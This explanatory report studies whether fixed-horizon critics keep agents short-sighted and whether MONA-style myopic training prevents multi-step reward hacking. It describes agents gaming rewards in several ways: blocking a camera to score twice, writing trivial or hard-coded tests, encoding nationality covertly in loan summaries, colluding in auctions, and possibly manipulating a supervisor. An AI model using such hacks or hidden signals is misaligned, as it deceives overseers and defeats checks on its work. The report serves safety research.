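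*Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* proves that each problem with a finite number of states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a window length beyond which every best first action is also optimal over an infinite horizon. The paper also gives an upper limit on that length.

Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof. Δ is the smallest gap, in any state, between the infinite-horizon value of an optimal action and that of a non-optimal one. It is greater than zero because there are finitely many states and actions. As the horizon grows, the fixed-horizon values approach the infinite-horizon ones. Once they all differ by less than Δ/2, no non-optimal action can look best, so extending the horizon further can't lead to a worse first action.

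In the warehouse, with a discount of 0.99, turning right at the fork is worth about 13.5 and turning left 0.99, so Δ is about 12.5. No reward is negative or larger than 100, so the rewards after step H can add at most 100 × 0.99ᴴ/(1 − 0.99) to the value of an action. This falls below 12.5 at H = 665, so any window of at least 665 steps guarantees that the robot turns right. A window of 200 steps is enough here because the delivery happens at step 200. The general bound is longer because it allows for the largest possible reward on every later step.

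The theorem concerns only the beginning of a plan. If the plan covers T steps and the problem needs a window longer than K, the first T − K actions are optimal for the infinite horizon, but the last K may not be, because the agent may plan to collect a reward whose penalty falls outside the window. A sliding-window agent makes a new plan before it reaches those steps, so its critic can be wrong about the end of the plan without affecting what the agent does now.

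Control researchers use sliding windows for this reason, and call the method rolling-horizon control. According to *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the error from planning only H steps ahead shrinks exponentially as H grows, at a rate set by the discount factor. The paper adds that the value chosen for the end of the window is still critical, because the window must be finite. A pure fixed-horizon critic sets that value to zero. *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs* (Feinberg and He, 2025) also cites the turnpike result to justify rolling-horizon methods.

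Without a discount, the result needs further conditions. Piunovskiy shows that it is sufficient for each extra step in the horizon to eventually add the same amount to the value of every state. The first actions then maximise the average reward per step. The A and B example meets this condition because, from horizon 3 onwards, each extra step adds 0.5 to the value of A, B and the state where the agent incurs the penalty.

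Piunovskiy also gives an example where the condition fails and the best choice keeps changing, no matter how long the window gets. A walker moves down a numbered path towards zero and earns points for each move until it passes the end. One kind of move always covers two squares and pays 2 points. The other pays slightly more, say 2.2, and covers two or three squares with equal probability. From every odd-numbered square, however far from the end, the second move is better even though it pays less per square on average, because it gives the walker a chance to switch to even-numbered squares, which lead to a better finish. The distance left to walk corresponds to the number of steps left in a window.

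Lattimore and Hutter's corridor is a harder case because it has infinitely many states as well as no discount. An agent with a two-step window walks on forever because the last reward in the window is always the largest, and extending the window to any finite length doesn't change this.

Even where a turnpike theorem applies, the window it requires depends on the rewards. A robot with a 200-step window could behave exactly like one with an unlimited horizon until someone placed a delivery worth a billion points 1,000 steps down the right corridor, beyond the existing one. If the robot then had to choose between stopping for the first delivery and continuing to the second, it might need a 1,000-step window.

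A designer therefore can't tell from good long-term behaviour in one environment whether the agent has a strict cut-off. In the original A and B example, an agent with a window of 3 stays in A forever, as a far-sighted agent would. If B had a second exit that led to a large reward on the fourth step from A and gave no reward before that, the far-sighted agent would go to B, but the agent with a window of 3 would still stay in A.

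## By what routes can far-future value come back in?

A fixed-horizon critic leaves out every reward beyond its window, but designers usually build and choose the other parts of the planner to get good long-run results. Distant rewards can influence the planner's choices in at least six ways. A genuine fixed-horizon critic, in which the value estimate for each horizon is learned only from those for shorter horizons, blocks only some of them.

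| Where distant reward can enter | Does a genuine fixed-horizon critic keep it out? |
|---|---|
| The critic's training target | Yes |
| The reward itself | No |
| The policy that proposes plans to the search | No |
| Layers the critic shares with longer-range predictions | Only if those layers can represent all the predictions accurately |
| Selection among trained agents | No |
| Goals that the training objective did not specify | No |

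### A critic that is short in name only

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, try to infer what people want and how far ahead they plan from their behaviour. In the study, 52 people steered a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 drove a simulated car on a highway. The method, SC-AIRL, trains a separate policy and critic for each of several planning depths, from 2 to 10 steps for the pedestrian and from 12 to 24 for the car. It then learns which mixture of depths best fits a person's choices in each situation. On new episodes, it predicted the pedestrian's next action correctly 65% of the time, compared with 55% for a standard method with no depth limit. On the highway, it was correct 72% of the time, compared with 63% for the standard method.

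The 2-step critic in this method does not predict two steps of reward. Apart from a factor that gives later corrections less weight, the target for the h-step critic is

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_h + \gamma^h V^h(s_h)$$

The last term here is the critic's own prediction for a later state, so the critic settles on the full discounted value. In a fixed-horizon critic, that term would be zero. In the three-state loop that gives a reward of 6 for leaving C, with a discount of 0.99, a 3-step critic trained this way would settle at about 198 for state A, compared with 5.88 for a fixed-horizon critic.

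Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the critic approximates the value beyond the window, and they show in an appendix that with an exact critic every depth would give the same estimate of an action's value. The depth only determines how much of the estimate comes from observed rewards and how much from the critic. They also prove that no discount factor can reproduce a weighting that stops after h steps, but the proof covers only the rewards that the method adds up explicitly. A successful crossing earns up to 100 points at the end of the episode, and through the critic those points can influence even the 2-step policy from the start.

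This may be a reasonable model of human planning, since people probably have some sense of what lies beyond the steps they think through. But a designer who wanted a short-sighted agent and relied on the name "2-step" would instead get one with an ordinary critic.

The update rule shows whether a critic lets in far-future value through bootstrapping. Each time the critic bootstraps, the remaining horizon must fall by the number of rewards just counted, and the value must be zero when no steps remain. The size of the predictions provides another check. If rewards never exceed 1, an h-step prediction above h is wrong. The critic may be counting later rewards, or its errors may have built up.

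### Rewards that already contain the future

Even a genuine fixed-horizon critic sums whatever rewards the designer supplies. When the real reward is rare, designers often add a bonus for progress. In potential-based shaping, they choose a function Φ that scores how promising each state is, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. For an agent with an unlimited horizon, this bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

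It does change what a short-sighted agent does. Over three steps, the bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. Over h steps the total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)] = \gamma^h\Phi(s_h) - \Phi(s_0)$$

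Every plan starts from the same state, so Φ(s₀) can't affect the choice between plans. The other term is the same term a planner would add if it used Φ as a critic at the end of the window. If Φ estimates long-run value, the planner has an ordinary critic again, even though its own critic counts only h rewards.

In the extreme case, Φ is the optimal value function V\*. The shaped reward for a single step is then r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), which averages zero for the best action and is negative on average for every other. An agent that maximises only this reward acts optimally over an unlimited horizon. At the warehouse fork, with a discount of 0.99, the shaped reward is 0 for turning right and about −12.5 for turning left. A robot with a one-step window would therefore turn right, even though the delivery is 200 steps away.

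This robot can pass or fail the strict cut-off test, depending on which rewards the tester changes. Changing only the shaped rewards beyond the window does not affect its choice. But if the tester reduces the delivery reward from 100 points to 5 and recomputes Φ, the robot turns left. A useful test has to change the original rewards and then recompute everything the designer derived from them.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, use shaping to make learning easier. They derive the shaping potential Φ from an expert's estimated costs and have the agent optimise only k steps. They show that if Φ is wrong by ε, a one-step agent can lose on the order of γε/(1 − γ), while a k-step agent loses at most on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). With a discount of 0.99, the factors multiplying ε are 99 for one step and about 9.5 for ten. Shortening the horizon therefore makes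 the agent depend more on the estimates of future cost built into the reward, including their errors.

Rewards can influence a planner's choices in more ways than a critic that assigns values to leaf states. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that every leaf value has an equivalent shaped reward, but some rewards have no equivalent leaf value. For example, a reward can favour one of two plans that start and end in the same states but pass through different states in between, while a leaf value must treat their endings alike. Removing the critic from a planner therefore doesn't limit how much foresight a designer can build into its behaviour through rewards.

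To improve planners with limited computing power, Sorg and colleagues tuned the planner's reward to maximise the return the designer cared about. If the planner searches its tree completely, V\* at the leaves already corrects for the short search, so tuning the reward can't help. Planners that only sample the tree also make errors above the leaves, and for them tuned rewards could outperform even the best leaf values.

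The same sum appears in Kim and colleagues' SC-AIRL. The standard version of their method learns a shaping term along with the reward. They set this term to zero to stop a value for the end of the window from entering the reward, but they kept that value in the critic, so far-future value can still enter there.

A designer who knows Φ can cancel the effect of shaping exactly by starting the fixed-horizon recursion from −Φ(s) instead of zero. After one step, the γΦ(s′) in the bonus cancels the −γΦ(s′) from the critic, and the same terms cancel at each longer horizon. Every action's value then equals its unshaped value minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the agent chooses as if there were no shaping.

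This remedy fails if foresight is mixed into the reward in an unknown way, for example because a person rated how promising each action looked. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately get foresight this way, from an overseer's approval. A designer who wants to exclude the distant future has to examine how the rewards are produced as well as how the critic adds them up.

### A search that considers only far-sighted plans

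Few planners can evaluate every action sequence, so many use a learned policy to propose promising ones. If that policy learned from full outcomes, rewards beyond the horizon help determine which plans the search considers. Those rewards can therefore affect the planner's choice even if every score excludes them.

Suppose the warehouse robot scores plans with an exact 10-step window, but a far-sighted policy proposes all of them. Because of the delivery, this policy proposes the left corridor 0.1% of the time. If the planner samples 512 plans, there is a 60% chance that none of them goes left, in which case the robot turns right. If the policy proposed the left corridor 1% of the time, that chance would be 0.6%. TD-MPC2 takes only a small share of its plans from its learned policy, which should weaken the effect.

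Ties are harder to fix. Without the parcel, both corridors would score zero over 10 steps, and further search could not separate them. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold's planner averages the proposed sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores. If all the scores were equal, it would return the plain average, so the proposal policy would in effect make the decision. In tasks where rewards are rare, this is likely to happen more often as the window gets shorter.

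Sorg and colleagues describe a related bias in UCT, a tree search that uses its results so far to decide which branches to sample next. Its early samples include poor actions, which distort its estimates. As the number of samples grows, the estimates converge to those of a complete search to the same depth. The influence of a proposal policy should fade similarly, provided the policy gives every action some chance and there are no ties.

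A designer can check for this influence by giving the planner many more plans to score, or by replacing the learned proposals with random ones. If the choice changes, the learned proposals may have been affecting it, although it could also change because the random proposals are worse. A more reliable solution is to train the proposal policy on the same fixed-horizon values that the planner uses, so that neither learns from rewards beyond the window.

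### Features shared with longer-range predictions

If a shared network like De Asis and colleagues' predicts value over both 10 and 200 steps, distant rewards affect the hidden layers that the 10-step output depends on, even when the planner uses only that output.

The effect is easy to calculate in a very small network. At the warehouse fork, without a discount, the left corridor is worth 1 point over both 10 and 200 steps. The right corridor is worth 0 over 10 steps and 100 over 200. Suppose the network computes only one feature of each corridor and predicts the value at each horizon by multiplying that feature by a separate weight. The fit with the lowest total squared error across all four values uses the feature almost entirely for the 100-point delivery.

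| Corridor | True 10-step value | 10-step prediction, delivery of 100 | 10-step prediction, no delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

With the delivery, the 10-step output is higher for the right corridor, although nobody trained that output on the delivery. Without the delivery, the same network predicts both 10-step values correctly and the robot turns left. A second feature would make all four predictions exact and remove the leak.

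Far-future value therefore leaks in through approximation error, which should be smaller in a large network. The size of the leak in practice is unclear, because there seems to be no published measurement for a fixed-horizon critic. The leak could matter most in unfamiliar states, where errors are largest, or when two actions have nearly equal short-range values.

Separate networks avoid the problem, and Kim and colleagues give each depth its own critic. Preventing the longer-range outputs from changing the shared layers during training takes less compute. The designer can also make h the longest horizon the network predicts, so that no output is trained on rewards beyond h. However, hidden layers taken from a network previously trained on full returns may already reflect distant rewards.

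### Selecting agents by their long-run results

Suppose a designer trains warehouse robots with horizons of 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, lets each one work for a day, and keeps the one that collects the most reward. The 10-, 50- and 100-step robots take the parcel, so the designer keeps one of the other two. Each robot has a strict cut-off, but the designer chose that cut-off because of a reward 200 steps away. Choosing among training runs this way favours critics whose errors happen to lead to good long-run results, even if every robot has the same horizon.

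In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how such an outer loop affects short-sighted learners. In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. On each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that action and its previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
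|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next step. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should therefore defect every time and earn −0.5 per step, while an agent that always cooperates earns 0. Agents trained with a standard learning algorithm and a discount factor of 0 almost always learned to defect, as intended.

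Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The agents' own learning rule still had a discount of 0. With large populations and frequent replacement, they often learned to cooperate. Selection used only the reward on the last step before each replacement, but that reward was one point higher if the agent had cooperated on the previous step.

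Two further experiments separated the possible causes. In one, the outer loop adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over a set number of steps, and they cooperated only when that number was greater than one. So an outer loop with a longer horizon is enough to make the agents cooperate.

The other experiment had no outer loop, just Q-learning with a discount of 0, which is the same as fixed-horizon Q-learning with h = 1. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when Krueger and colleagues started it with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and with cooperation as its previous action. Otherwise it always learned to defect. The agent could not observe its previous action, but it usually repeated it, so cooperation tended to occur just after cooperation, when rewards were higher. The critic therefore credited the present action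 with a benefit that came from the previous one. The proof that a fixed-horizon critic has a strict cut-off assumes exact values for fully described states, and here the state was incomplete. Including the previous action would prevent this misattribution.

To counter the outer loop, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection, though cooperation sometimes still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent replacement.

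The remedy didn't work in the more realistic test, a simulated news recommender. Users became more interested in the topics the recommender showed them, and the types of user it served well visited more often. A recommender could therefore improve its accuracy either by predicting people better or by making them more predictable. Population-based training raised accuracy faster and changed users' interests more. Above about 60% accuracy, it changed interests more even when the recommenders compared were equally accurate.

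*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later tried a different remedy on a version of the same recommender, changing the score used for selection but not the learning rule. Each recommender was scored as if users' preferences were what they would have been without its influence, for example by keeping them at their starting values. This reduced the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Moving recommenders between environments slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate. Removing the incentive to change preferences didn't eliminate the drift, because showing people a topic made them more interested in it. Some drift remained under every method, even with random recommendations.

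These experiments used far more selection than a designer would use in comparing a few finished agents. Choosing the best of 20 runs can convey at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits about what works in the long run. The later recommender experiment repeated selection every 10 steps for 2,000 steps, copying the winners' weights each time. To limit this route, a designer can fix h in advance, compare only a few runs, and score them on short-range results in situations the agents didn't create.

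Selection can also continue after release. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the copies or successive versions of a deployed agent as a population in which selection favours the behaviour that produces the fastest long-run growth. If companies keep the versions of an agent that serve them best over several years, distant results will shape the surviving agents whatever horizon their critics have.

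It is less certain whether selection produces agents that plan for the distant future. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 forum post, describes a hypothetical outer loop that selects the systems that collect the most stamps over many days. One commenter objects that this would produce systems that repeat whatever led to stamps in the past, without necessarily predicting the results of their actions. Another replies that a system able to look ahead would adapt faster and so be selected. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each policy was a single number, the probability of defecting, so far-sighted behaviour doesn't require far-sighted planning.

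### Goals that the objective did not specify

An agent can also learn a goal other than the one its training rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the well-known case of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour in training. Similarly, a network trained on short-range rewards could acquire a long-range goal that happens to produce good short-range results.

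A planner can acquire a far-future goal only if some part of it is complex enough to contain one. A table of h-step values or an exhaustive search can't contain such a goal, but a large network that proposes plans or predicts values might, especially if it has already learned from other data.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that short-sighted training usually produces short-sighted choices. Researchers trained transformers using only rewards and compared their decisions with those of several known rules. The decisions were closest to those of a planner that considers the whole task when the reward depended on the final outcome, and to those of a rule that looks one step ahead when each step had its own reward. But this comparison only identifies the nearest of a few candidate rules, and the transformers might behave differently in situations unlike those in training.

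An agent could also care only about the present and still act for the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* returns to its button, which gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next, and describes several ways in which this could happen:

- The agent reasons that its earlier selves think as it does. If they all press, each of them after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if they all refrain, each gets 0. It therefore refrains, although its own choice can't change what its earlier selves did.
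- The agent is unsure what time it is. If pressing the button costs 10 points in every episode after the thousandth, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that point will refrain for its own present benefit.
- The agent suspects that an earlier self is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, so it acts in that earlier self's interests.
- The agent's short-term goal is simply not to press the button.

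Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents reached something like the first case without any reasoning, because their experience linked present cooperation with past cooperation. The last case means that neither good behaviour nor proof of short-sightedness can prove an agent safe, since every sequence of actions fits some short-term goal. According to the post, a goal chosen specifically to do well in training is unlikely to matter in practice, because it is more complicated than most alternatives and training has no obvious path towards it.

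The post suggests designing agents that refuse to reason this way and always act as if their choice had no connection with those of their other selves. A comment on the post argues that current reinforcement learning already pushes in this direction because it reinforces individual actions, and that selecting whole policies would push the other way. A fixed-horizon planner that calculates only the direct results of its actions also has the desired property, as long as its networks don't reason this way internally.

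Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) connects these goals with selection by considering which motives would help an AI system survive training and gain influence once deployed. Some systems might want that influence for its own sake, and others as a means to something else. A mixture of unrelated motives could also lead to the same behaviour. A short critic horizon doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because all of them can produce high short-range reward.

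### The dispute over myopic training

If short-sighted training may still produce an agent that plans far ahead, it is reasonable to ask what the training achieves. The dispute is mostly about agents with a one-step horizon whose supervisor rates each action when the agent takes it.

Critics of short-sighted training first object that it transfers the job of predicting an action's long-run effects from the agent to the supervisor. A supervisor who trains a Go program by its results only needs to recognise a win, but one who rates each move as it happens has to understand why the move is good, which may require more skill than the program has.

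They add that the agent may end up thinking about the distant future anyway. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's rating of an action. Whatever the ratings are, M is also the optimal long-run value function for the reward

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

If the supervisor rates actions by their long-run value, predicting those ratings well may require the same planning as earning the long-run reward. In that case, a one-step objective would not keep the agent from planning further ahead.

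The third objection is that the agent could manipulate its supervisor. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo in which an agent writes a novel containing propaganda in favour of AI. A supervisor who reads the propaganda to judge the plan may be persuaded by it and approve, while one who doesn't read it is less able to judge whether the novel will succeed. The critics conclude that any supervisor able to predict the plan in enough detail to train a capable agent could also be influenced by it.

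Defenders of short-sighted training mostly accept that it doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking. They argue that small errors in a supervisor's ratings of each action lead to only small errors in behaviour, unless the supervisor is wrong about many steps in a consistent way. An agent that maximises long-run reward, by contrast, will look for any state where the reward is too high and may do a great deal to reach it. In one well-known example, a boat in a racing game circled endlessly to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action would probably not have approved of the circling.

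Some defenders prefer to train the agent to imitate the supervisor, who then never has to judge the agent's plans. Others suggest waiting until the results are visible before rating each action. This makes ratings more accurate, but it also brings back the incentive to manipulate, because a plan that deceives the supervisor at the end earns approval for all its earlier steps. Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, similarly argues that short training episodes meant to teach long-term planning make the system more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the episode.

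Much of the critics' argument applies to a fixed-horizon value function only if its rewards already contain long-run judgements. If the rewards are simply for events such as collecting a parcel, the 10-step values contain no information about a delivery at step 200. The formula can still rewrite those values as the solution to some long-run problem, but that problem leaves out the delivery, so solving it gives the agent no reason to plan for one. Once a designer adds a supervisor's ratings to make the agent useful on longer tasks, the cut-off no longer limits how far ahead the agent effectively plans, and safety depends on how well the supervisor judges each step.

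## Does a shorter horizon prevent multi-step reward hacking?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025. Agents that optimised only one step ahead avoided hacks that the same kind of agent learned under ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the experiments were small, and the researchers built each environment around a hack they already knew about.

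A strategy counts as multi-step reward hacking here if it earns a high return in a way the designers wouldn't want, and if at least two of its steps are necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. For example, an agent might block a security camera to cheat later. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so the agent has a reason to do it only if it takes the later reward into account.

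### An overseer's approval in place of a leaf value

In the basic version of MONA, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward from the environment and r^A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to judge this without seeing what the action leads to.

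A longer version adds up several rewards before it turns to the overseer:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{M} \gamma^k\, r^I(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\Big] + r^A(s_{t+M+1}, a_{t+M+1})$$

This sum has the same form as a planner's score for a simulated sequence, with the overseer's approval in place of the leaf value. An ordinary critic learns its estimate from rewards that agents obtained, including by hacking, while an overseer approves only of plans that make sense to the overseer. A designer can move gradually from MONA to ordinary reinforcement learning by raising M. The printed sum contains M + 1 rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues treat M = 1 as the one-step method elsewhere, so from here on a horizon of M means M rewards.

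A step lasts until the environment next responds, so it is one move in a gridworld and a whole reply of up to 4,096 tokens in the coding experiment described below.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a 4 × 4 grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom-left corner. A camera to the right of the grid points along the bottom row towards the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 on every move. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, the episode continues after the other goes in, and the agent can score with both.

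To create agents with different horizons, Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which starts with a value of zero in every state and applies the fixed-horizon recursion once per round. After M rounds, an agent that picks the highest-valued action is therefore acting on an exact M-step critic with no search. (An agent that correctly predicted its own later choices could behave differently when M is above 1.)

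Suppose, for illustration, that from some starting position, pushing in one box takes 4 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 12. The intended behaviour then earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and the hack earns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88.

| Horizon | Without approval | With perfect approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 moves | No box | One box |
| 4 to 11 moves | One box | One box |
| 12 moves or more | Both boxes | Both boxes |

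With a horizon of 3 and no approval, the agent has nothing to guide it because no reward is within reach. Approval solves this because the overseer can recognise a move in the right direction. This widens the safe range only by making shorter horizons usable, and doesn't change the point at which hacking becomes worthwhile.

A planner with a 3-step search and an exact 9-step critic would also hack from this position, because its window is 12 moves.

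Farquhar and colleagues tried horizons from 1 move to 50, the full length of an episode, from many starting positions. Their approval signal was the value function of a policy that pushes in one box and stops. With perfect approval, the one-step agent did not hack, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. They also added random noise to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9, which is almost as large as the reward for one box. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave strong performance without hacking.

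They also removed the approval, which is the closest published test of acting on a pure fixed-horizon critic. The agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, as in the invented example. It hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, presumably because noise can reward moves that happen to block the camera.

On larger grids, up to 7 × 7, the agent needed a longer horizon for both the intended behaviour and the hack. In another variant, the boxes were partly see-through, so the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking.

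The M-step formula counts approval once, at the end of the window, but the value-iteration code adds it to the reward on every step. The two agree if approval measures how much an action improves the agent's prospects, which is how Farquhar and colleagues first describe it. The intermediate terms then cancel when the improvements are added up, as in potential-based shaping, so only the prospects at the end of the window affect the choice.

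The appendix, however, describes the approval as the value function itself. In that case, an agent with a horizon of 2 standing one push from the hole would earn 0.99 by finishing. It would earn 0.97 + 0.98 = 1.95 by stepping away and coming back, so it would never finish. Since agents with longer horizons did finish the task, the experiments probably used something closer to the first description.

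### When a longer horizon is safer

Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that a longer horizon always brings more hacking. Their counterexample is the three-step problem mentioned earlier, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 along one path, and −1, 10 and −100 along the other, would give these totals. With these rewards, the one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. An agent that looks three steps ahead compares 91 with −91 and takes the first. The one-step agent does well by luck, because the path with the higher first reward also has the higher total.

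An agent can also complete a hack longer than its horizon by luck. Suppose blocking the camera takes the first 3 of the 12 moves in the invented example. An agent with a horizon of 9 would never block the camera to get the second box in. But if it blocked the camera for some other reason, the remaining 9 moves would fit within its horizon, and it would push in both boxes. A small bonus for tidying boxes against the right-hand wall could be enough to make it block the camera.

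This is why nobody can prove that a horizon of M rules out every hack longer than M. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one the agent is optimised to find, because strategies that look good but are secretly bad are hard to stumble on. That is plausible for elaborate schemes, but less reassuring when the agent takes the first steps because an overseer approves of them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post that the path to a serious hack might also be the one that seems best to people at every step.

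### Neural networks and a partial reproduction

Value iteration works only when the agent can store a value for every state. Farquhar and colleagues therefore repeated the Camera Dropbox comparison with a neural network trained by PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Over ten runs of each method, the network learned the hack under ordinary training and the intended behaviour under MONA.

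Another experiment started MONA training from a network that already hacked every time. The network unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as a new network took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. So MONA can remove a hack the agent already knows, not just keep the agent from discovering it, because the training no longer rewards setting up the hack.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reran the value-iteration version of this experiment but took the headline figures for neural networks from result files that Google DeepMind had released, so those figures are not an independent replication. The paper's new contribution is an attempt to replace the perfect approval, which no real overseer could provide. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the hack,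 then used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |
| Source of figures | Released files | Released files | Heath's own run |

With learned approval, the agent did not hack, but it rarely did anything useful either. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training could either improve performance or bring back the hacking. No run lasted more than 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run. The zero in the last column is therefore very weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

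### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues tested a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks of two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests, while MONA produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, but MONA did not. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the second step also trained the first step.

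In the loan experiment, the researchers arranged for nationality to always predict the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The overseer was another language model that penalised summaries for mentioning nationality. In a further test, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the reward that a frozen copy of the model earned when it made the loan decision from the summary.

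The hidden nationality reappeared in the tone of the summaries. The agent still optimised only one step, but a suitably warm or cold summary led the frozen copy to the rewarded decision, which earned the agent more approval. In planning terms, the researchers had put an ordinary critic back at the leaf. Because this critic evaluated the frozen model's behaviour rather than the agent's own, the agent no longer had a reason to cooperate with its later self, but it still had a reason to steer whatever made the decision.

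To test whether the original hack needed two coordinated steps, Farquhar and colleagues compared the trained agent's decisions with those of a frozen model that read the same summaries. Early in ordinary training, the agent had little advantage over the frozen model, so its summaries were steering almost any reader and the hack needed little coordination. Later the agent gained a large advantage because it had learned to decode its own hints, and the hack then needed both steps.

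Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes:

- The safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans that the overseers could carry out.
- Predicting how useful an action is for an agent that will carry on by itself allows more ambitious plans. They expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
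- A prediction market might forecast better, but its traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone why.
- Playing out the real episode and using its final reward would simply recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

A third language-model experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce a lasting hack for a short horizon to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding and earned more when they did, but they went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with the training set-up.

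### Hacks that fit inside one step

A short horizon does not prevent a single action from earning an undeserved reward. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a function that checked for each test and returned the expected answer. This takes only one step, so MONA encourages it as much as ordinary training does. A penalty for long code removed this incentive in the experiment.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, partly because there was little serious reward hacking to prevent. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes current agents as often hard-coding answers to the tests that check their work, or exploiting the tests themselves. A shorter horizon might help against exploiting the tests, which may take several steps, but hard-coding can fit in a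 single step.

Training on one reply at a time doesn't prevent hacking either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot learned to get high scores from a model that rates replies. Its score kept rising, while its performance on a separate benchmark first improved and then fell. This happened whether training covered single replies or whole conversations, and the chatbot used some of the same tricks in both cases, such as asking several questions at once. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) reports that detailed rewards for intermediate steps can lead to hacking and pull training away from the real goal. A one-step agent is guided only by immediate rewards and approval, so mistakes in them matter more.

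Farquhar and colleagues argue that replacing multi-step hacks with single-step ones is still progress. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation, and designers can choose steps small enough to limit the damage. They recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm.

If each step in the invented camera example covered 12 moves, a one-step agent could carry out the whole hack, and only the overseer's judgement could stop it. The limit may also have to tighten as agents improve, because a more capable agent can do more in one step.

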